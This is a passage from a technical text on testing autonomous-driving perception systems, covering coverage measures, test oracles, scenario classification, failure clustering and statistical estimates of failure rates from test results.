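To cover the operating conditions, engineers first need a list of them. An ontology is a structured list of what can occur in a scene, with rules for how the elements can be combined. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a model of this kind, in which one rule sets visibility to its maximum when there is no fog. Such rules keep a generator from producing impossible combinations.

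Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations. Suppose the conditions for the pedestrian detector are four levels of light, four kinds of weather, adult or child, three kinds of clothing and three degrees of occlusion. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 288 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values, such as "child" and "rain", occurs together in at least one test. Each test contains ten pairs, and 16 well-chosen tests cover every possible pair.

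Pairwise tests can miss a weakness that depends on three conditions. If the detector fails only for children at night in rain, the engineers need a test with that combination. A set of 16 tests can include at most half of the 32 combinations of light, weather and age. Covering every combination of three conditions would take at least 48 tests.

Pairwise coverage also depends on which labels are listed. Sahu and Carlan measured it for their railway images and found 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%. But they had chosen the labels by hand, and the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no label for fog. Adding fog to the images lowered the network's score by 14 percentage points. One image is enough to cover a pair, so a data set can have complete coverage and still contain only one image of a child in the rain.

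Coverage and failure search work well together. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used pairwise combinations of road and weather to choose the starting scenarios for their evolutionary search, so it began with a wide range of conditions before concentrating on the dangerous ones.

### Neuron coverage

In conventional software, engineers often measure how many lines of code their tests execute. This is of little use for a neural network, because almost any image runs through the same code. *DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead:

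neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

If four of a network's six neurons exceed the threshold, coverage is 67%. If the threshold is raised so that only one neuron exceeds it, coverage falls to 17%. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This suggested that even a large test set left some of a network's behaviour untested, and that tests that activated the remaining neurons would find more defects.

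Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To two standard methods of making adversarial examples, they added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, then measured the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

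Only two of the 64 results for different networks, attacks and thresholds showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher neuron coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising it can make a test set worse, although they do not call the measure useless.

Most of the correlations were weak, and some were positive and others negative, so they are better evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide than that it does harm. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose from zero to its highest value, but part of the drop may be because the attack had to optimize for two goals at once. The experiment counted only successful attacks as defects, so it did not test whether neuron coverage helps to find natural failures, such as failing to detect a child at dusk.

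An earlier paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), helps explain why neuron coverage had looked so promising. It argues that the defects found in previous studies probably came from the search for adversarial images, not from the high coverage. Sahu and Carlan's results also suggest this. They generated images to trigger combinations of neurons that were missing from their stop-sign tests, and the network missed 98.33% of the signs. With a miss rate this high, an engineer would want to check whether the images still looked like stop signs.

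Researchers have since proposed many refinements, but some lack basic properties of a coverage measure. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a well-known refinement that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though engineers have run more tests.

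Neural Coverage ignores tests that would lower its value, so the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The metric also has no upper limit, so engineers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough.

### Testing for known types of defect

Sahu and Carlan propose organising tests around the ways in which a component is likely to fail. Their process has four steps:

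1. Choose a measure of the test data, such as pairwise coverage, and identify the type of defect that it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure. If the data fall short of the target, add new examples.
3. Run the component on the new examples. If its performance drops, the examples are good tests.
4. Repeat the process with another measure, to look for other types of defect.

For the pedestrian detector, engineers could first look for conditions missing from the test set. They might notice that it has no images of children at dusk, add some, and find that the detector misses 30% of the children in them. They could then test for a different type of defect, such as sensitivity to a dirty lens. In Sahu and Carlan's terms, a test set is adequate when it reveals defects of every type that the engineers have identified as critical to safety.

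This is more useful than counting neurons because each test has a reason that a safety engineer can understand and dispute. But the result depends on the list of defect types, just as pairwise coverage depends on the list of conditions. The third step also selects examples that the component gets wrong, so the miss rate on the final test set will be higher than in normal use. Engineers should also keep the examples that the component handles well. If the detector finds every child at dusk, those images are evidence that it works in these conditions, even though the third step would not select them.

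Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that any test set will leave gaps and recommend a monitor that rejects unusual inputs while the system is running. In their stop-sign experiment, the miss rate on the snowy images that the monitor accepted was 7.9%, down from 32.6%. For emergency braking, this figure overstates the improvement, because a pedestrian whom the monitor rejects is still missed. SMIRK's anomaly detector has the same problem.

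### When a search finds nothing

If a search runs for three hours without finding a collision, that is evidence only about the scenarios the program could generate. The worked example varied walking speed, timing and light. If it had found no collision, the engineers would still not know how the system handles rain, cyclists or a pedestrian who stops halfway across.

The test budget also limits what engineers can conclude from a search that finds no failures. If failures occupy one thousandth of the parameter space, 360 random scenarios have a 30% chance of hitting one. An evolutionary search can do much better when near misses guide it toward a failure, but it can also get stuck in a harmless region, and no simple formula gives its chance of success. In Sorokin and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, six runs of the same detailed search found between 32 and 150 failures, so engineers should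 run a search several times before they rely on an empty result.

A search in an unsuitable simulator can miss every failure. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a scenario in which another car cuts in front. Six searches in the simple simulator tried about 600 scenarios each, and the detailed simulator confirmed no failures from any of them. Searches in the detailed simulator found 129 failures on average, with about half as many scenarios. In the pedestrian scenario, the team reran a sample of SimFusion's tests that had passed in the simple simulator, and 20% of them failed in the detailed one.

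Even two detailed simulators can give different results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) ran the same search on a pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators. In both, the system was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h, but this was the only consistent conclusion about when it failed.

The rule that defines a failure can be wrong as well. In Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' early results, curved roads did not appear dangerous. An error in the calculated time to collision had caused the program to label some collisions as harmless. The engineers noticed because the result contradicted what they knew about cameras on curves. They might not have noticed a similar error in a less familiar situation.

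Engineers can test the search itself by running it, with the same budget, on a mutant, such as a detector trained without images taken at dusk. Finding nothing in the real detector means very little if the search also misses the weakness planted in the mutant. If the search finds that weakness, the empty result is stronger evidence, at least for weaknesses of a similar kind and size.

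## Judging and classifying tests automatically

A test generator can run thousands of scenarios overnight, far more than engineers can watch, so programs have to judge and sort the results. A test oracle checks whether a test passed, a scenario classifier labels the kind of situation it represents, and failure clustering groups failures that seem to share a cause.

Suppose a simulated car hits a child who runs out from behind a van at dusk. The oracle records a failure, the classifier labels the test "hidden pedestrian, poor light", and the clustering program groups it with 40 other collisions in which the detector reacted too late. Confusing these decisions leads to mistakes, because a rare scenario is not a failure if the car handles it well, and two collisions in the same kind of scenario can have different causes.

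### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding what counts as correct output. Testers of conventional software can often write down the correct output in advance, but nobody can do this for every image that a car's camera might record.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two ways a verdict can be wrong. False rejection means failing a car that did nothing wrong, for example because the scenario gave it no chance to avoid the crash. False acceptance means passing a car that has not shown that it drives safely. In their example, a car reaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed, so the test cannot distinguish careful driving from ignoring traffic lights.

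All the usual partial solutions make both kinds of mistake.

| Oracle | A failure it misses | A false alarm it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator ground truth | The detector overlooks a pedestrian, who happens to walk clear in time | A pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop |
| Formal safety rules | The car passes a stopped school bus, and no rule mentions school buses | The car crosses a lane marking to get around roadworks |
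| Metamorphic relation | The detector overlooks the same child before and after the image is brightened | Brightening makes a pale coat vanish into the background |
| Comparison of models | All the models overlook the same child | The tested detector is right and the others are wrong |
| Vision-language model as judge | The car drifts slightly out of its lane in a turn | The model takes a folded stop sign on a school bus for an extended one |

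### Ground truth and written rules

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can check for collisions without recognising objects in images. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts a collision when the boxes around two vehicles overlap. It finds traffic-light and stop-sign violations by comparing each car's recorded movement with the positions and states of the lights and signs.

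These checks are precise but narrow. For an emergency braking system, engineers should also record when the detector first found the pedestrian and when the brakes came on, so they can tell whether the car avoided the pedestrian by braking properly or by luck.

Formal safety rules can cover more, such as the distance to other vehicles or the position in the lane, but they miss anything their writers left out. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that drives past a school bus with its stop sign extended. The robotaxi would satisfy rules that cover only collisions, lanes and speed, but this behaviour led US accident investigators to open an inquiry into Waymo.

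Rules also raise many false alarms. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for recordings in which human drivers scored badly on a standard set of seven rules on matters such as collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. Only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second windows from these recordings showed real failures.

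Language models can write the rules too. In *MANGO* (2026), which tests models that control robots, one agent writes a rule for each task using the simulator's functions. Another agent checks for misused functions, inconsistent parameters and invalid logic. This catches badly formed rules, but a well-formed rule can still set the wrong limit, such as one that lets a car pass ten centimetres from a pedestrian.

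### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, so engineers can test the system without knowing the correct output for either. *MarMot* (2023) divides the relation into an input relation, such as "the second image is slightly brighter", and an output relation, such as "the answer stays almost the same". Under this example, the pedestrian detector must find the same pedestrian after a small change in brightness.

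Engineers have to define when two boxes mark the same pedestrian. A common measure divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover. *TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic-light detectors, gives 0.5 as an example threshold. If a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high moves 10 pixels sideways, the overlap is 3,000 pixels and the total area is 5,000, which gives 0.6, so the boxes match. A move of 20 pixels gives 0.33, which is too low for a match.

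*TigAug* also uses relations in which the answer should change. If a program turns a red light green in the image, the detector should report green. This can expose a detector that ignores colour, a fault that no test with added fog or brightness would reveal.

The tolerance is a compromise between missed failures and false alarms. *DeepTest* (2017) tested networks that predict steering angles. Requiring exactly the same angle for both images would raise many false alarms, because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles. *DeepTest* therefore used this condition:

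(human's angle − network's angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × average squared error on the original images

If the average squared error is 4 square degrees and λ is 3, the network's angle may differ from the human driver's by up to √12, or about 3.5 degrees. Because the condition uses the human's angle for every original image, it needs labelled data, which a pure metamorphic relation does not.

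Rotating an image by 30 degrees can change the correct steering angle, so *DeepTest* excluded alterations that raised the average error too much. This avoids false alarms but can also hide a serious weakness. If a network steered badly in every foggy image, the average error for fog would be high and the filter would discard the fog tests.

*MarMot* warns that satisfying a metamorphic relation does not guarantee correct behaviour. For example, a detector that never reports anyone would pass every brightness test.

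### Comparing several models

Running several detectors on the same image, as *DeepXplore* does, exposes only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose two detectors each get 5% of images wrong and are both right or both wrong on 97.5%, the level of agreement Mania and colleagues measured among candidates from an architecture search. They disagree on the other 2.5%, and the tested detector is wrong in half of these cases.

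The comparison therefore exposes only a quarter of the tested detector's mistakes, on 1.25% of images, and raises false alarms on just as many images. Models with different designs and training data should do better, but they may all miss a child who is almost invisible in the image.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can judge a recording directly. Sun and colleagues tested several judges on 1,083 windows, 23.3% of which annotators had labelled as failures. The table gives each judge's ROC AUC, which is how often it rates a reasonable window above a failure. Guessing would score 50%.

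| Judge | AUC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 57.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy was 76.7%, which a judge could match by calling every window reasonable. The model's AUC shows that it could not distinguish good driving from bad. Newer models may do better, but engineers should compare them with the same baseline before trusting them.

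DriveJudge combines a vision-language model with seven rules. The model selects the rules that apply to the situation, and ordinary software calculates and averages the scores. For example, if a car scores 0.3 for lane keeping and 1 for each of the other six rules, its equally weighted average is 0.9. If the model excludes lane keeping because of roadworks, the average rises to 1.

This approach works much better than either method alone, although DriveJudge still ranks about one pair in five wrongly. The test included only recordings in which the driver had scored badly on the rules, so it measures how well a judge separates the rules' false alarms from real failures, but not whether it can find failures that the rules miss. DriveJudge can switch off any of the seven rules, including the one for collisions, which engineers should keep on in an emergency braking test.

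Even a correct pass applies only to the test in question. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a hard test but fail an easier one, contrary to what engineers often assume.

### Sorting recorded drives

Test fleets record far more driving than anyone can watch, and engineers need to know which scenarios the recordings contain. One approach is to train a neural network on labelled sensor signals. In 2018, engineers developing tests for lane-keeping systems did this with recordings of eleven drives around Graz, Austria, which they labelled by hand with 13 types of scenario, such as a lane change, a left curve or a roundabout. The network processed ten signals, including speed, steering angle and position in the lane, a few seconds at a time.

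The network classified 81.6% of the test data correctly when it could use signals from before and after each moment, and 79.6% when it could use only earlier ones. It sometimes confused lane changes with curves, which produce similar signals. Some types were very rare in the recordings, so the overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the network recognises them.

Hand labelling also covers only the types engineers have thought of. Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Learning with the Random Forest Algorithm*, instead used a program to find groups among 5,131 simulated motorway scenarios. They described each scenario by 47 features, such as distances to surrounding vehicles, and trained a random forest of 300 decision trees to distinguish the scenarios from artificial noise.

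Two scenarios count as similar if they take similar paths through the trees. For each tree, the similarity is the number of nodes on both paths divided by the number on at least one. If one scenario passes through three nodes and another through four, and they share the first two, the similarity is 2 / (3 + 4 − 2) = 0.4. The program averages the similarity over all the trees and displays the results as a grid, with similar scenarios next to each other. The researchers then picked out 100 clusters by eye.

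A second random forest assigned new scenarios to these clusters and left uncertain ones unassigned. It assigned 34% of the new scenarios at the strictest setting and 98% at the loosest. There were no independent labels to check the assignments against, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. The unassigned scenarios are worth examining because some may belong to types that were rare in the first data set.

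### Searching with language and vision models

Newer methods let engineers search for a scenario by describing it. Ramdhan and colleagues convert each video frame into a scene graph, a list of the objects and how they relate to each other. Engineers write the scenario as a formula in temporal logic. For example, a formula can describe a car that is in the right-hand lane until it partly enters the test car's lane, then stays partly in that lane until it is directly in front of the test car. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite adds details such as the weather.

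The researchers tested the method on 850 recordings of 15 seconds each from the public data set Argoverse 2. With video alone, it found 28% of the 64 cases in which a car cut in from the right, and 39% of its detections were correct. With the data set's maps and annotated vehicle positions, it found 78% of them, and 94% of its detections were correct.

The reference labels for the cut-ins came from another program, which applied similar rules to the same maps and vehicle positions. Humans checked only a sample, so the higher figures partly measure agreement between two programs with the same inputs. The weather labels were checked better, by comparison with human labels, and the F1 score was 94% for weather and 98% for the state of the road surface.

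*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a scenario description into a search program. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of clips with the scenario that the program finds) and specificity (the share of other clips that it rejects). A single request to the best of three models scored 68.0% on validation data, and the complete system scored 79.8%. The highest score in the 2026 competition was 80.75%.

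Part of the improvement came from running each program on real recordings and giving the language model a summary of the results. This revealed reversed relationships, such as "in front of" instead of "behind", and limits so strict that no clip qualified. A limit that excluded only the unusual cases would be harder to notice, because the search would still return plausible clips.

The input given to the model also matters. In *nuReasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rates 30-second clips from 1 (routine) to 10 (extremely rare) using one image per second, so a child who is visible for half a second has only a 50% chance of appearing in any of the images. Descriptions can also be too general. In *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management* (2025), a model asked about a car's speed, acceleration and braking began by describing a car on a bridge with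 a clear view ahead.

### A rare scenario in 100,000 clips

A classifier with high sensitivity and specificity can still select mostly irrelevant clips when the relevant ones are rare. Suppose 200 of 100,000 clips show a child running out from behind a parked van. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would, on average, select 190 of those clips and 998 others, so only about 16% of the selected clips would show the child.

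| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with the scenario | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other clips | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,188 selected clips (16%) were selected correctly. The classifier wrongly selects 1% of the clips it should reject, but there are 499 times as many of those as there are clips it should select.

Ramdhan and colleagues' search for stopped school buses shows the same effect. Seven of 857 recordings showed a bus with its stop sign extended. The method found all seven but also selected seven others, so half its selections were wrong despite a balanced accuracy of 99.6%. If only one recording in 10,000 showed such a bus, the same specificity would produce about 80 false positives for every true one.

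Errors like these can badly distort a coverage claim. If a project requires 500 clips of the child scenario, the classifier's count of 1,188 appears to meet the target, although only 190 of the selected clips show that scenario. With pairwise coverage, a single mislabelled clip can make a missing pair appear covered.

The false clips also make the pedestrian detector look safer than it is. If it fails in 20% of the real clips and 1% of the others, it will fail in about 48 of the 1,188 selected clips, so its failure rate in this scenario will appear to be 4% instead of 20%.

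When a category is empty, engineers should also look at the clips before they report a gap. Ramdhan and colleagues' coverage table lists no cases of following another car in rain, but 114 on wet roads. The rain may have stopped before these recordings, or the model may have labelled light rain as cloud.

The ten missed clips may matter more than the 998 false positives. A classifier learns mainly from typical examples, so it is most likely to miss a child who is mostly hidden, in costume or barely visible in the dark. The pedestrian detector is likely to miss these children too. If 20 of the 200 clips are unusual and all ten misses are among them, the sensitivity for unusual clips is only 50%.

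The school-bus result rests on a few easy cases. No bus in the public data set had its stop sign out, so the researchers added seven dashcam videos from the internet, choosing only steady ones in which a person could clearly see the extended sign. Even for such clear cases, detecting all seven is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 65%, at 95% confidence.

### Sampling audits

To measure a classifier's errors, engineers have people label random samples of the clips it selected and the clips it rejected. At 30 seconds per clip, a person can watch all 1,188 selected clips in about ten hours and remove the false positives. Watching all 98,812 rejected clips would take over 800 hours.

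Checking a small sample of rejected clips reveals very little about the classifier's misses. A sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten misses. If reviewers find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier missed fewer than about 300 clips, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 39%. To show that it missed no more than 20, they would need to check about 13,000 rejected clips and find no misses.

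Engineers can reduce the work by checking more of the clips that the classifier nearly selected. Suppose 2,000 clips scored just below the threshold and contain six of the ten misses. Reviewers can find these six in about 17 hours. They still need a random sample of the low-scoring clips, because the strangest cases may be there. When they combine the results, they must weight each group by its size, or the clips near the threshold will count too heavily.

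Engineers can also check the classifier against a second search method, preferably one that doesn't use the camera. For example, they could look at every clip in which the driver braked hard. If 40 of these show a child running out and the classifier selected 34 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 94%. But this estimate covers only children whom the driver noticed.

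The reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one rejected clip in 1,000 as showing the scenario, those errors alone add about 99 misses to the estimate, almost ten times the real number. At least two people should therefore check every apparent miss, without seeing the classifier's answer or each other's. Oracles need the same kind of audit, including a sample of tests that passed, since engineers usually investigate only the failures.

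### Grouping failures by cause

A search may produce hundreds of failures that come from only a few weaknesses. The simplest way to group them is by what happened. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* sorts collisions by three characteristics with 8, 11 and 11 possible values, which gives 968 types. This helps remove near-duplicates, but a single weakness, such as slow detection in poor light, could cause collisions of many types, and collisions of one type could have several causes.

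Clustering programs group failures by features of the scenario instead. A common method, K-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The table shows six tests in which the detector missed a pedestrian.

| Failure | Light | Share of pedestrian hidden |
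|---|---|---|
| A | 20 lux | 0% |
| B | 30 lux | 10% |
| C | 25 lux | 5% |
| D | 1,000 lux | 60% |
| E | 900 lux | 70% |
| F | 20 lux | 65% |

A, B and C clearly belong together, as do D and E. F could belong to either group. If light and the hidden share are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, with 1,000 lux as 1, K-means with two centres puts F with the dark scenes A, B and C. If the hidden share counts double, F joins D and E.

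The clusters are therefore only suggestions about the cause. To test them, engineers can rerun F once in good light with the pedestrian still hidden, and once in the dark with the pedestrian in full view. If the detector fails only when the pedestrian is hidden, F belongs with D and E. If it fails in both reruns, either condition alone is enough to cause the failure, so fixing one will not fix F.

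Engineers can also cluster explanations of the failures, such as heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the detector's output. If the heatmaps for 20 failures all highlight the edge of a parked van, the detector may be treating the pedestrian as part of the van. This can reveal a shared cause that the scenario's settings don't show, but heatmaps are only approximate explanations and need the same kind of check.

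Failures in tests on real hardware are harder to sort because the evidence is long recordings of many signals. Abboush (2024), in *Machine Learning-based Intelligent Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Real-Time Validation Process*, explains that engineers rely either on commercial tools, which are poor at recognising critical faults, or on experts who study the recordings. Abboush instead injects sensor faults into hardware-in-the-loop tests to produce recordings with known causes. Neural networks trained on these recordings then recognise the same faults in later tests, even when several occur at once.

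For unknown faults, the dissertation uses a denoising autoencoder. This network compresses a noisy recording into a short list of numbers and is trained to reconstruct the clean version from them. The numbers keep the main patterns and leave out much of the noise, so K-means can use them to group similar recordings. Abboush applied the method to a petrol engine and to a simulated vehicle in traffic.

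These groups are based on symptoms. A speed sensor stuck at 50 km/h and a software error that stops updating the speed can produce the same recording, although one needs a new sensor and the other a code change. The method was developed with injected sensor faults, so engineers would need to check how well it groups other kinds of fault.

Once engineers have a group of failures, they can look for similar recordings to use in training. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a driving competition, describes using a vision-language model to tag 5,258 clips with details such as traffic density. A program then looks for clips whose tags resemble the scenarios in which the driving model failed. But similar tags indicate a similar situation, not necessarily the same cause of failure. If the detector missed a pedestrian at dusk because a van hid most of the body, adding clips of pedestrians in full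 view at dusk is unlikely to help.

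## From test results to a failure rate

Sorted test results show where a pedestrian detector fails, but safety standards limit how often a system may fail. Engineers need statistics to estimate the failure rate from test results, even when a long test has produced no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

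(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, its failure probability is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, the bound is about 1% for an emergency braking system that stops for 300 pedestrians in a row. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. One failure in the test raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

The 95% means that a system that fails more often than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The probability that this particular system meets the bound depends on both the test result and what the engineers knew about the system beforehand.

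The rule works only if the trials are independent and represent real operation. Video frames of the same few pedestrians are not independent, and tests on 300 pedestrians on a sunny afternoon provide no evidence about the failure rate at night.

### Three billion hours without a failure

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one car. A thousand cars running day and night would need about 342 years. A system that just met the target would have a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test, and a system with a tenth of that failure rate would still have about a one in four chance.

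Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1,141,550 years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would go 114 years before any of them failed.

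They also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate the trend in failure probability as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, it fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This helps with a system that receives one input a day, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more a second, and SMIRK processes ten images a second.

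Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion failure-free hours or start with strong reasons to trust the system.

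Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a self-driving car does at least as well would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Measuring its fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to support a claim about the injury rate.

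Waymo's fleet has since driven over 200 million miles without a driver, so driving these distances is now possible. But Waymo could collect most of those miles only by putting the cars into service, and because the cars ran several versions of the software, not all of the miles are evidence about the latest version.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

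### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it. They may have verified parts of it mathematically or used a similar design for years. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and nobody can justify every detail of one. When the test produces few or no failures, those details can determine the estimated failure rate.

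*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. Before testing, the engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at or below a goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

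If the test has no fatalities, the worst distribution puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the bound p that the engineers want to demonstrate. A bad car with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n miles, the odds that the car meets the bound are

θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

where θ is the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε to a hundredth of it. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1.

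| Starting confidence | Starting odds | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | none |

The last row follows from the formula and shows how much the conclusion depends on the starting confidence. Engineers who begin 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver don't need a road test to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. No amount of testing can support a bound below ε, because the engineers have stated no belief about lower rates.

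The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, but SMIRK has no such subsystem. It could also come from a record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this is (n + 1) / (n + 2) after n successes in n projects, so eight comparable systems that all met the goal would justify 90%. But showing that even one of them had met a goal this strict would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles.

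A fatality during the test is strong evidence against the prior belief, because a car that safe would be very unlikely to have one. In an example with one fatality and a stricter bound, the conservative method required 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for ordinary Bayesian inference that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

The method also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record each failure but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

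### From fault injections to hazards per hour

The rule of three also applies to the 5,000 random fault injections that produced no hazard in the two driving systems, DriveAV and Apollo. At 95% confidence, at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, of faults like these cause a hazard in scenes like these. To get a rate per hour, engineers multiply by how often faults occur:

hazards per hour = faults per hour × share of faults that cause a hazard

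If a car's computer has one fault per million hours and each fault causes 0.0006 hazards on average, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.0006 = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below one per billion hours. Small changes to the assumptions can push the rate above that level, so a few weeks of simulation may not replace 342,000 years of driving.

| Assumption | Share causing a hazard, at most | Faults per hour | Hazards per hour, at most |
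|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 injections count | 0.06% | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Only the 2,400 bit flips in DriveAV count | 0.125% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Faults are 100 times as common | 0.06% | 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The fault rate covers only faults that change a driving command | 6.5% | 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The second row matters because the 5,000 injections came from more than one system and more than one fault model. Only the injections into the system a manufacturer sells are direct evidence about that system.

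The last row applies when the fault rate comes from a source that counts only faults with a visible effect. Such a rate already excludes masked faults, so the relevant trials are only the bit flips that changed a driving command. About 1.9% of the 2,400 flips did so, or roughly 46, and 3/46 is 6.5%. Multiplying by 0.06% instead is an easy mistake to make, and it would count the masking twice.

The injected faults also have to last about as long as real ones. Data-centre estimates put manufacturing defects at one chip in 1,000, with a defective chip producing one wrong output in about 1,100 hours. Averaged over all chips, that is roughly one wrong output per million hours, but the errors would all occur repeatedly in one car out of every thousand. A campaign that injects only single, brief bit flips gives no bound on that car's failure rate.

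The scenes are another weak point, because the bit flips in DriveAV are a large sample of faults but cover only three motorway scenarios. If critical moments are ten times as common in city traffic, the hazard rate there could be about ten times as high. The bound also doubles if the program that checks for hazards detects only half of them.

Even if every assumption held, 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ would cover only hazards caused by random hardware faults, not the detector's own mistakes.

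### Why a count of failures is not a rate

DriveFI's targeted search found 460 hazardous faults, while random injection found none. Both results can be right because a bound of 0.06% still allows up to 177 hazardous faults among the 295,200 candidates in the Apollo scenarios. A good search could find all of them without changing how often they occur.

The search found more than 177, so the 0.06% figure cannot hold for those candidates. It still holds for the milder mix of faults that the random campaign sampled. Neither result gives a failure rate on the road without an estimate of how often real faults produce values as extreme as DriveFI's.

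Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give a general formula for the overall failure probability in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. It multiplies how often each type of scenario occurs by how often the system fails in it, then adds the results for all types. The table applies the formula to an imaginary braking system, with 1,000 tests of each type.

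| Scenario | Share of encounters | Failure probability | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, pedestrian in full view | 97.99% | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dusk, pedestrian in full view | 2% | 0.1% | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
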